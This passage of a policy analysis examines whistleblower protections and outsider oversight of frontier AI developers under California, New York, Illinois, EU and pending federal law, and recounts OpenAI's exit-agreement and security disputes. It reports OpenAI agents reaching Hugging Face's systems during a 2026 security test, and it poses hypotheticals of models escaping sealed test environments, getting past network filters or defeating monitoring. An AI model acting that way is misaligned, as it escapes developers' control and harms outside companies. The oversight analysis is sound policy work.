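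Most whistleblower laws for private companies protect only reports of illegality. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The statutes that cover private companies mostly deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. In a letter released by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 campaign groups told a Senate committee that disclosures by technology workers were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal".

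Some workers already have wider protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A related statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors who report the same kind of danger. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so their staff might be able to use it, although a court could require the danger to relate to the contract. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states in protecting reports of danger, but Illinois has also protected them since 2025.

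The table compares the main laws with a pending federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Proof and remedies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Report was a contributing factor; employer needs clear and convincing evidence. Injunctions, legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
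| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Illegality; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | No special burden on the employer. Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Illegality; substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Supervisors, government agencies | Good-faith belief. Reinstatement, back pay, damages | In force |
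| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including volunteers and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Employer must prove it had other grounds. Remedies under national law | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Same burdens as SB 53. Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Pending |

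### State laws

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, defines "covered employee" in a way that includes an engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities. The definition probably excludes an accountant who sees the company cut that engineer's budget, and it excludes contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

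A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A worker needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. But a report that a model could shut down one hospital's computers, causing about ten deaths, would fall below the threshold.

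Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for this threshold, but the law also protects workers who report that a company has broken SB 53's own requirements, and this protection may prove more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer commits in its framework to testing models in isolation, a worker who finds a leak in that isolation can report a violation without estimating how many people it might kill. However, a developer can reduce its exposure by writing a vague framework. Workers who are not covered employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report illegal conduct.

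SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The updates could encourage reports from workers who stay silent because they expect the company to ignore them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It regulates the safety practices of frontier developers but has no whistleblower section, so workers there rely on section 740 of the Labor Law. Section 740 is broader than SB 53 because it covers workers in any job and dangers that are not catastrophic. A worker must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315, but the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects reports of danger at any kind of company.

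Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

### The European approach

The European Union has dealt with the gap partly by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which can include losing control of a model. A company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law, so a worker who reports the danger may also be reporting a breach.

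If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the Whistleblower Directive presumes that the harm was retaliation. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Workers can report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

The directive will help fewer frontier researchers than its wording suggests, because many of them work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but she would probably struggle to enforce a European right against an employer that fired her for it.

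### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Office of Senator Chris Coons says in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from talking to the government.

The U.S. Senate bill protects a worker who reports "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill doesn't define "substantial and specific", but in cases about government employees, judges have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A report that a model got past the company's network filter twice last week might meet that test, though a general claim that advanced AI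 is dangerous probably wouldn't.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a worker would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

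The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but wrongly believes that the company has failed to respond. The qualification also has a purpose. Developers run tests to find dangers, and without it the law might cover a report of almost any alarming test result, even one that engineers were already dealing with. But the first person to notice a danger can't yet be reporting a failure to respond to it, so on a literal reading the most useful report might have no protection.

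Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't reach a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury decide it. The bill would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses to keep these claims out of court. Arbitration is usually private, so colleagues with the same worry may never hear about the case.

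Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, workers would have to file a complaint with the Labor Department before they could sue. The bill sends those complaints through the procedure in the aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports a six-year limit, but that applies only to the lawsuit. Unless Congress or the courts change the 90-day deadline, a worker who waits four months to file a complaint could lose her claim, while a nuclear worker who waited that long would still have two months left.

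In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

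Grassley tried again in late September, this time by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill at the start of December, mainly about exports of AI chips. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers.

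The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, also included whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues think Grassley's bill is stronger. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters of the Great American AI Act later split it up, and that its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act could weaken whistleblower protection in California. As introduced, it would bar states from setting their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. If California could no longer require developers to follow their published frameworks, workers could no longer report breaches of that duty, and SB 53 would protect little besides reports of catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since proposed letting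 more protective state laws stand.

### One researcher and four people she could tell

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests models for a large developer. She notices that a new model has twice reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment, and she fears that it will escape and attack another company's computers. Her fear is realistic, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a security test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

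If she tells her manager, SB 53 protects her as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that an escape could cause catastrophic harm, or that the leak breaches the company's published framework. The federal bill would protect her if she told her manager that the company had failed to deal with the first leak. If she reported that leak as soon as she saw it, the company could argue that it hadn't failed, because it hadn't yet had time to deal with the leak.

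Under SB 53, an employee can report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The law doesn't include the state's Office of Emergency Services among these recipients, although developers must send their incident reports there. Under the federal bill, an employee could report to any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress.

An outside evaluator's staff may understand an employee's evidence faster than anyone in government. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a report to them, and the employee has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. European law lets a company hire an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, so an evaluator with that job could receive protected reports. A developer in the United States could appoint one voluntarily, but its promise not to retaliate would be enforceable only as far as the contract allowed.

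Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects her if she goes to a journalist. The EU directive would, if she had already reported to the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action in time (usually three months), or if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule. A company could fairly object that an article describing the leak might show attackers how to exploit it, and that nobody can make the information secret again. The objection is weaker if she tells the journalist that the leak exists without explaining how it works.

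The law therefore protects her most if she tells a manager or a government agency, even if neither understands the problem as well as the evaluator would.

### Disputed gaps

The federal bill covers independent contractors, but not the employees of an evaluation organisation that tests a model under a partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend its protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point out that Congress and the Supreme Court have already extended the law on reporting shareholder fraud beyond a public company's staff.

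A developer can revoke a tester's access when she finds something inconvenient, but Sayidali and colleagues accept that the developer may also have a good reason, such as a breach of the terms of service. A court would have to determine why access was revoked. The usual remedies also fit badly, because an unpaid tester would get nothing from double back pay. Restoring her access would be more useful, if the court did so before the company replaced the model.

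**Equity.** Suppose the engineer with $2 million of equity also earns $400,000 a year, and wins her case 18 months after the company fired her. Double back pay would give her $1.2 million, which is $600,000 more than the salary she missed. If the court refused to compensate her for the shares, she would still be $1.4 million worse off than if she had kept quiet. The bill allows "any other appropriate remedy", so a court might include the equity. But shares in a private company have no market price, and Sayidali and colleagues worry that a judge would call their value speculative. They note that employees often rely on company-controlled sales to cash out their shares, so a company could also retaliate by excluding someone from the next sale. They want Congress to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

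**Visas.** Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention immigration status. The ban on discriminating "in any other manner" might already cover a threat to someone's visa, but a worker could have to leave the country before she could go to court. A worker on an H-1B visa, which many technology companies use, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. She would have to wait 180 days before she could take an undecided case to court. The fall in complaints that Grittner and Johnson found among Hispanic workers suggests that fear of immigration consequences can stop people from reporting, although AI researchers are in a very different position from undocumented labourers.

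**Trade secrets.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity, too, leaves out reports of dangers that no one suspects are illegal. The AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company might argue that handing over its test results was unlawful because they were trade secrets and no law had been broken. Adding a sentence that extends the immunity to disclosures protected by the bill would resolve this problem.

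The bill has no procedure for classified information. A worker on a classified project can commit a crime by describing it to an official who lacks the right clearance, so the phrase "any Member of Congress" is misleadingly broad for her. She would need to use the separate channels for national security work, such as an inspector general. There are good reasons not to let each employee decide which secrets to reveal, but a company could make its riskiest work harder to report by doing it under a classified contract.

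Under the bill, a company that retaliates must compensate the whistleblower but pays no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose presuming that an employer is retaliating if it punishes someone within 90 days of their report. This would help honest workers who can't see the company's internal messages, but it would also help those who report something only because they expect to be fired.

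### Agreements that silence people in advance

The federal bill would stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but it would do less to stop such agreements from deterring people from speaking in the first place. The SEC's rule against impeding reports, Rule 21F-17, does address this deterrence, because the SEC can punish a company for a restrictive agreement even if nobody has obeyed it.

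The rule already applies to AI companies, including private ones, but only for securities violations. If the developer in the example told investors that it tests every model in isolation, knowing that this was false, the researcher could report a possible fraud to the SEC. No agreement could stop her, and she might receive 10% to 30% of any penalties if they exceeded $1 million. If the developer had told investors nothing about its testing, the rule probably wouldn't help. She would also need to report to the SEC to be protected from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the reward programme. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the act's anti-retaliation protections do not cover people who report only inside the company.

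Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to include a version of Rule 21F-17. Developers could still protect their trade secrets, since their contracts would only need an exception for protected reports. SB 53 already forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects, so in California the change would mostly matter to people who are not covered employees.

### Acting together

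Employees can also raise a concern as a group. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It excludes independent contractors and supervisors, so it does not cover some of the senior researchers who know most about a model.

The action must also concern the workers' own interests. In a 2004 case, nursing home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat. The National Labor Relations Board held that the Act did not protect the call, because it was about the patients' welfare and not the employees' working conditions. A letter from AI researchers warning that a model endangers the public could go unprotected for the same reason. The Act would more likely protect them if they objected to an agreement that threatened their equity, since equity is part of their pay.

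Staff who are hard to replace may not need much legal protection. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Later that year, employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and in 2019 Google ended compulsory arbitration for its employees. Google was also under outside pressure, so the employees may not deserve all the credit. This kind of influence depends on many people knowing about the problem, and a researcher who has seen a leaking test environment may have only three colleagues who know about it.

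### What the companies promise

Some developers' policies go further than the law. In October 2024 OpenAI published a *Raising Concerns Policy*, which offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they may report to government agencies. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives workers that much freedom to speak in public.

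These promises are risky to rely on because the company wrote them, can change them and usually investigates any breach itself. If the company fires a worker despite them, a court may decide that they were never part of her contract. The promises would protect workers better if the company included them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, because breaking them could then violate state law.

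## What the law lets outsiders challenge at AI companies

An intervenor needs a decision to intervene in, which in nuclear licensing is the NRC's ruling on an application. A frontier developer generally needs nobody's permission to train or release a model, so outsiders have no application to read or proceeding to join.

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a licence or an open hearing before a company trains or releases a frontier model. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that states have been making their own rules while there is no comprehensive federal law. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers publish information, report incidents or undergo audits, but don't make them wait for approval.

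The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval for models either. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching a computing threshold, and the Commission can later order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Some AI products, such as certain medical devices, do need a certificate from an outside body before they can be sold. That body examines the product, not the underlying model, and holds no public hearing.

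### Reporting a company to the authorities

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much every 11 minutes, so the publicity may deter it more than the fine.

California's SB 53 lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, for example if a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt. The office must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review reports from the public. The law also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so an outsider who suspects a company hid an incident can't look up what it reported.

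Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the law's main distinguishing feature. An auditor can inspect internal records, but an outside critic who thinks the auditor asked the wrong questions doesn't get the same access.

Two California bills from 2025 would have affected outsiders in opposite ways. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let private bodies certify AI models and let developers use the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. This would have rewarded companies for meeting a higher standard, but also made it harder for injured people to sue.

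The EU's AI Act has three formal routes for raising a concern.

| Route | Who can use it | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 complaint | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | A national authority must take the complaint into account, but need not open a case |
| Article 89 complaint | A company that builds products on someone else's model | The Act does not require the European AI Office to investigate |
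| Article 90 alert | A panel of independent experts chosen by the Commission | The Commission may use its powers to assess the risk |

The broadest right to complain, in Article 85 of the EU AI Act, is the least useful against a frontier developer because complaints go to national authorities, while only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Members of the public can write to the AI Office, but only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain to it about the model's provider. Those companies may know the model well, but they depend on the provider and may not want to anger it.

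The expert panel is better placed because it can send an alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and can ask the Commission to demand information from the provider. An outsider with good evidence might therefore do well to persuade a panel member, though the panel doesn't have to consider the evidence.

European consumer groups may have a stronger tool, because the EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved groups enforce the AI Act in national courts. They can seek an order to stop a breach that may harm consumers, without proving that any particular consumer lost money. It is less clear whether a court would treat a developer's failure to assess catastrophic risk as a harm to consumers.

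### Why US federal courts turn challengers away

An American group would find it much harder to bring a case like that because it would have to show standing, including a concrete injury. Three Supreme Court decisions illustrate how strict the federal test is.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists objected that the government no longer had to consider endangered species when it funded projects abroad. Two members had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Court held that without such plans they faced no imminent injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not waive the injury requirement. A federal citizen suit against AI developers would face the same limit.

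*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose misleading reports had been sent to businesses could seek damages over the false alerts. The rest could not, because the error had stayed in the bureau's files. Someone who fears a dangerous model that no one has yet misused is in a similar position to this second group. However, the Court said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify a request for an injunction, which is the remedy a group worried about future harm would want.

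In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that had made an abortion drug easier to obtain. They did not prescribe the drug, but argued that they might have to treat women who suffered complications. The Supreme Court unanimously found this too speculative. It also held that a campaign group can't create the injury it needs to sue by spending its own money to oppose a decision. The drug already needed the agency's approval, so the case shows that a licensing system doesn't by itself let outsiders sue. Outsiders can take part in nuclear cases because the Atomic Energy Act separately gives them a hearing.

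Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents reached in July 2026, could probably pass the test for standing by pointing to the intrusion, the cost of cleaning up and the company whose agents did it. If a group of 10,000 people sued to stop OpenAI from releasing a more capable model, their injury would be in the future, would depend on what the model or its users do, and would fall on everyone else too. A judge might also doubt that an order against OpenAI would help if a competitor was about to release a similar model.

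Courts sometimes accept a small but measurable risk as grounds to sue. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule's extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly 500,000 members, so at least two of them could be expected to develop cancer because of it. The Supreme Court has since been more sceptical of such statistical arguments. A group suing over AI risks would also have the problem that estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgement, whereas scientists could estimate the effect of ozone loss on cancer from data.

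State courts don't have to follow the federal test, so a state legislature could let uninjured people sue. California already does this for toxic chemicals. Under Proposition 65, anyone acting in the public interest can sue a business that fails to post a required warning, if they give 60 days' notice and no public prosecutor takes up the case. The person who sues keeps a quarter of any penalty. Businesses complain that lawyers use the law to extract settlements over trivial risks. A similar right would work best against a developer that had failed to publish a required safety report, because a court could easily check whether the report had been published. A dispute over whether the report was good enough would leave much more room for the kind of settlements businesses complain about.

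### Who can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose?

OpenAI began as a charity, so its critics could argue that it had betrayed a purpose the law protects, but most of them could not make that argument in court. State attorneys general enforce charitable purposes on the public's behalf. Ordinary members of the public usually can't sue, even when the charity exists to benefit them. A charity's directors and some donors with a special interest can.

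Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, did get a case to trial. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously decided in May 2026 that he had brought his charitable trust claim too late, and the judge adopted that finding. Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop there, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Several claims remained, mainly about competition, although Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, described the verdict as the end of the legal battle. By mid-August, the judge had appointed a mediator but had not entered the separate judgment Musk had requested so that he could appeal immediately.

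The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence on safety. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to restructure after it made several commitments, including that a safety committee could halt a model's release. Campaign groups had spent months urging both officials to intervene, but the officials were already reviewing the restructuring, so it is hard to say how much the campaign achieved. Unlike the groups, the attorneys general could demand documents and bargain with OpenAI without showing that it had injured them.

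### Access by invitation

Some outsiders may soon see more of a frontier developer than any intervenor sees of a nuclear plant. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

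An embedded evaluator could examine unreleased models and question the staff who built them. But under a voluntary pledge, the company sets the terms and can end the arrangement. If an evaluator finds a week before release that a model can defeat the company's monitoring, and she insists on publishing the finding, the company could decline to renew her contract. She knows this when she writes her report. By contrast, an intervenor in a nuclear licensing case can oppose the applicant for years and remain a party.

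Contracts could reduce the problem by giving evaluators a fixed term and a right to publish. If a company advertises outside scrutiny and then quietly withdraws it, it might be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission could punish it for that. The evaluator would still depend on the company to agree to such a contract, or on the commission to bring a case.

### Verification bodies under the FRONTIER Act

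The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require some of this access. Its strictest rules would apply to frontier developers that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO), licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate.

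The bill defines precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

The bill also bars large developers from developing or running a frontier model unless they have registered. To register, a developer only has to give names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the official who receives the form does not decide whether the model is safe.

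Outsiders would have a much smaller role than the IVOs. Outsiders could report incidents, which the official "may" review, and read redacted versions of the IVOs' reports. Only federal or state officials could ask for a review of a redaction that hid too much, and nobody could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the full report.

But outsiders could comment on the regulations that set minimum standards for safety frameworks and for IVOs. This may be their best opportunity, since objections to emergency cooling at nuclear plants did more good when general rules were being written than when individual licences were being decided.

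The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives only the company a right to a hearing. A developer whose model the Secretary provisionally suspends could demand an expedited hearing and see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to justify it. No outsider could demand a hearing if the Secretary decided not to suspend a dangerous model. Prendergast's model could help predict the effects, because the Secretary would hear from companies about every order that was too strict, but from nobody with equal rights about an order that should have been issued. One reason for the difference is that the government should have to justify shutting down a company's product. Another is that a public hearing on an imminent danger could show attackers how to cause it.

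Supporters mostly praise the bill's flexibility. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King argues that licensing verifiers is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices keep changing. Fathom, an advocacy group, says the bill would create a competitive market of verifiers.

That competition could also weaken the system. In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, a public interest group risks losing out to competitors if it is lenient, but IVOs would compete for the companies they assess, so one that was too strict could lose its customer. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring IVOs to be independent of the industry. The government would also revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had found the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This threat should discourage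 careless work, but revocation would come late if the first sign of a problem was a catastrophe.

The bill would also shield IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so an IVO that was merely negligent would owe victims nothing. Without some protection, though, few organisations could afford to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage.

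### Would federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act's original ban on new state rules for transparency, audits and incident reporting targets laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). State attorneys general could instead help enforce the federal duties, but a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

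This is a narrower version of an idea in the Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the bill came. That draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws. In a letter reported by Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the provision in court to get state measures struck down. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the draft and welcomed the FRONTIER Act's narrower limits on state laws, according to Capitol Releases. The new bill would block fewer state laws than the draft, but it would block them indefinitely.

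Industry mainly argues that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told a panel in December that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses, Keith reports. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The small-business argument is weak here because the state frontier laws mostly burden a few very large companies. The argument against duplication is better, since filling out three different incident forms for the same event would take up engineers' time without making anyone safer.

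Trahan later proposed making the federal rules a "floor", which would let more protective state laws stand. She released a summary on 19 November but not the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state might give companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the federal bill, but cover more kinds of incident. Each side could then reasonably claim its law is stricter.

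The outcome matters to outsiders because only states can let people who have not been injured sue in their courts. If Congress adopted the original wording, California probably could not create new reporting duties for frontier developers and let residents enforce them, the way it lets residents enforce its chemical warning rules.

### Proposals to sue, block or license

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two federal bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create a right to sue over hacking by AI agents. Victims of a breach could recover money and might obtain internal documents. The threat of lawsuits could make developers more careful, but victims could sue only after a breach.

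Senate negotiators are considering letting the federal government block the release of unsafe AI models. Stan (2026) writes in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court, but mentions no similar right for outsiders. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency is created to protect the public.

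A full licensing system would give outsiders a regulatory decision to challenge, which they now lack. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need a regulator's authorisation to train any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model's release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and could release the model only if the model met the requirements.

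According to the proposal itself, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable tests for all of them, and a company might evade the system by using a model internally. A licence would also delay useful models, not only dangerous ones. Aircraft certification takes place mostly between the manufacturer and the regulator. If Congress copied it for AI without adding a right to intervene, people outside a developer would still have less say over a model than neighbours of a nuclear plant have over a reactor.

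## What has happened at AI companies since 2024

Critics of AI companies have no licensing cases to join, so they have relied mostly on publicity and on whatever access the companies chose to give them. The evidence on how well this has worked consists of individual cases, often described by people with a stake in them. Most of the cases concern OpenAI, which also gets more press attention than its competitors, so they can't show whether OpenAI treats critics worse than other developers do.

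### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because she was satisfied or because she had signed.

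Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported him saying that he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future. It counted him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about the clause threatening to do so. Piper then published company documents that contained such clauses, some of them signed by Altman. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

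This is the clearest case since 2024 of a challenge changing a company's practice. OpenAI gave up the agreements within a week of the first article, and Altman was openly responding to it. It was also an easy case, because anyone who read the clause could see the problem, and OpenAI lost very little by dropping it. The change didn't make any model safer by itself, but it removed one reason for knowledgeable people to stay quiet.

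### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven of them signed by name and six anonymously, and eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. They asked AI companies to

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks,
- let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise,
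- support a culture of open criticism, and
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI did some of this, but the letter probably deserves only part of the credit. Before the letter appeared, the company had already abandoned the exit agreements and had announced a whistleblower hotline in March. By the time it published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October, whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators, and several senators had written to the company. OpenAI did not adopt the boldest request, protection for people who publish confidential information as a last resort.

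### Years of warnings about security

Other warnings took much longer to have a visible effect. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, employees were telling its leaders that its security was too lax, according to five people cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

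Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo about his security concerns and shared it with the board. In April 2024 the company fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, and that the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written the memo. OpenAI later denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

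In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work, according to one of The Indian Express' sources. The move came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and years after the first warnings, so the attack is the more likely cause. The warnings may have had less visible effects earlier, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

In October the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If so, he took advantage of the wide internal access that his colleagues had complained about. But restricting that access also weakens oversight, because an employee who can see only her own team's work is less likely to notice a danger in another team's.

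### Closed forums and public testimony

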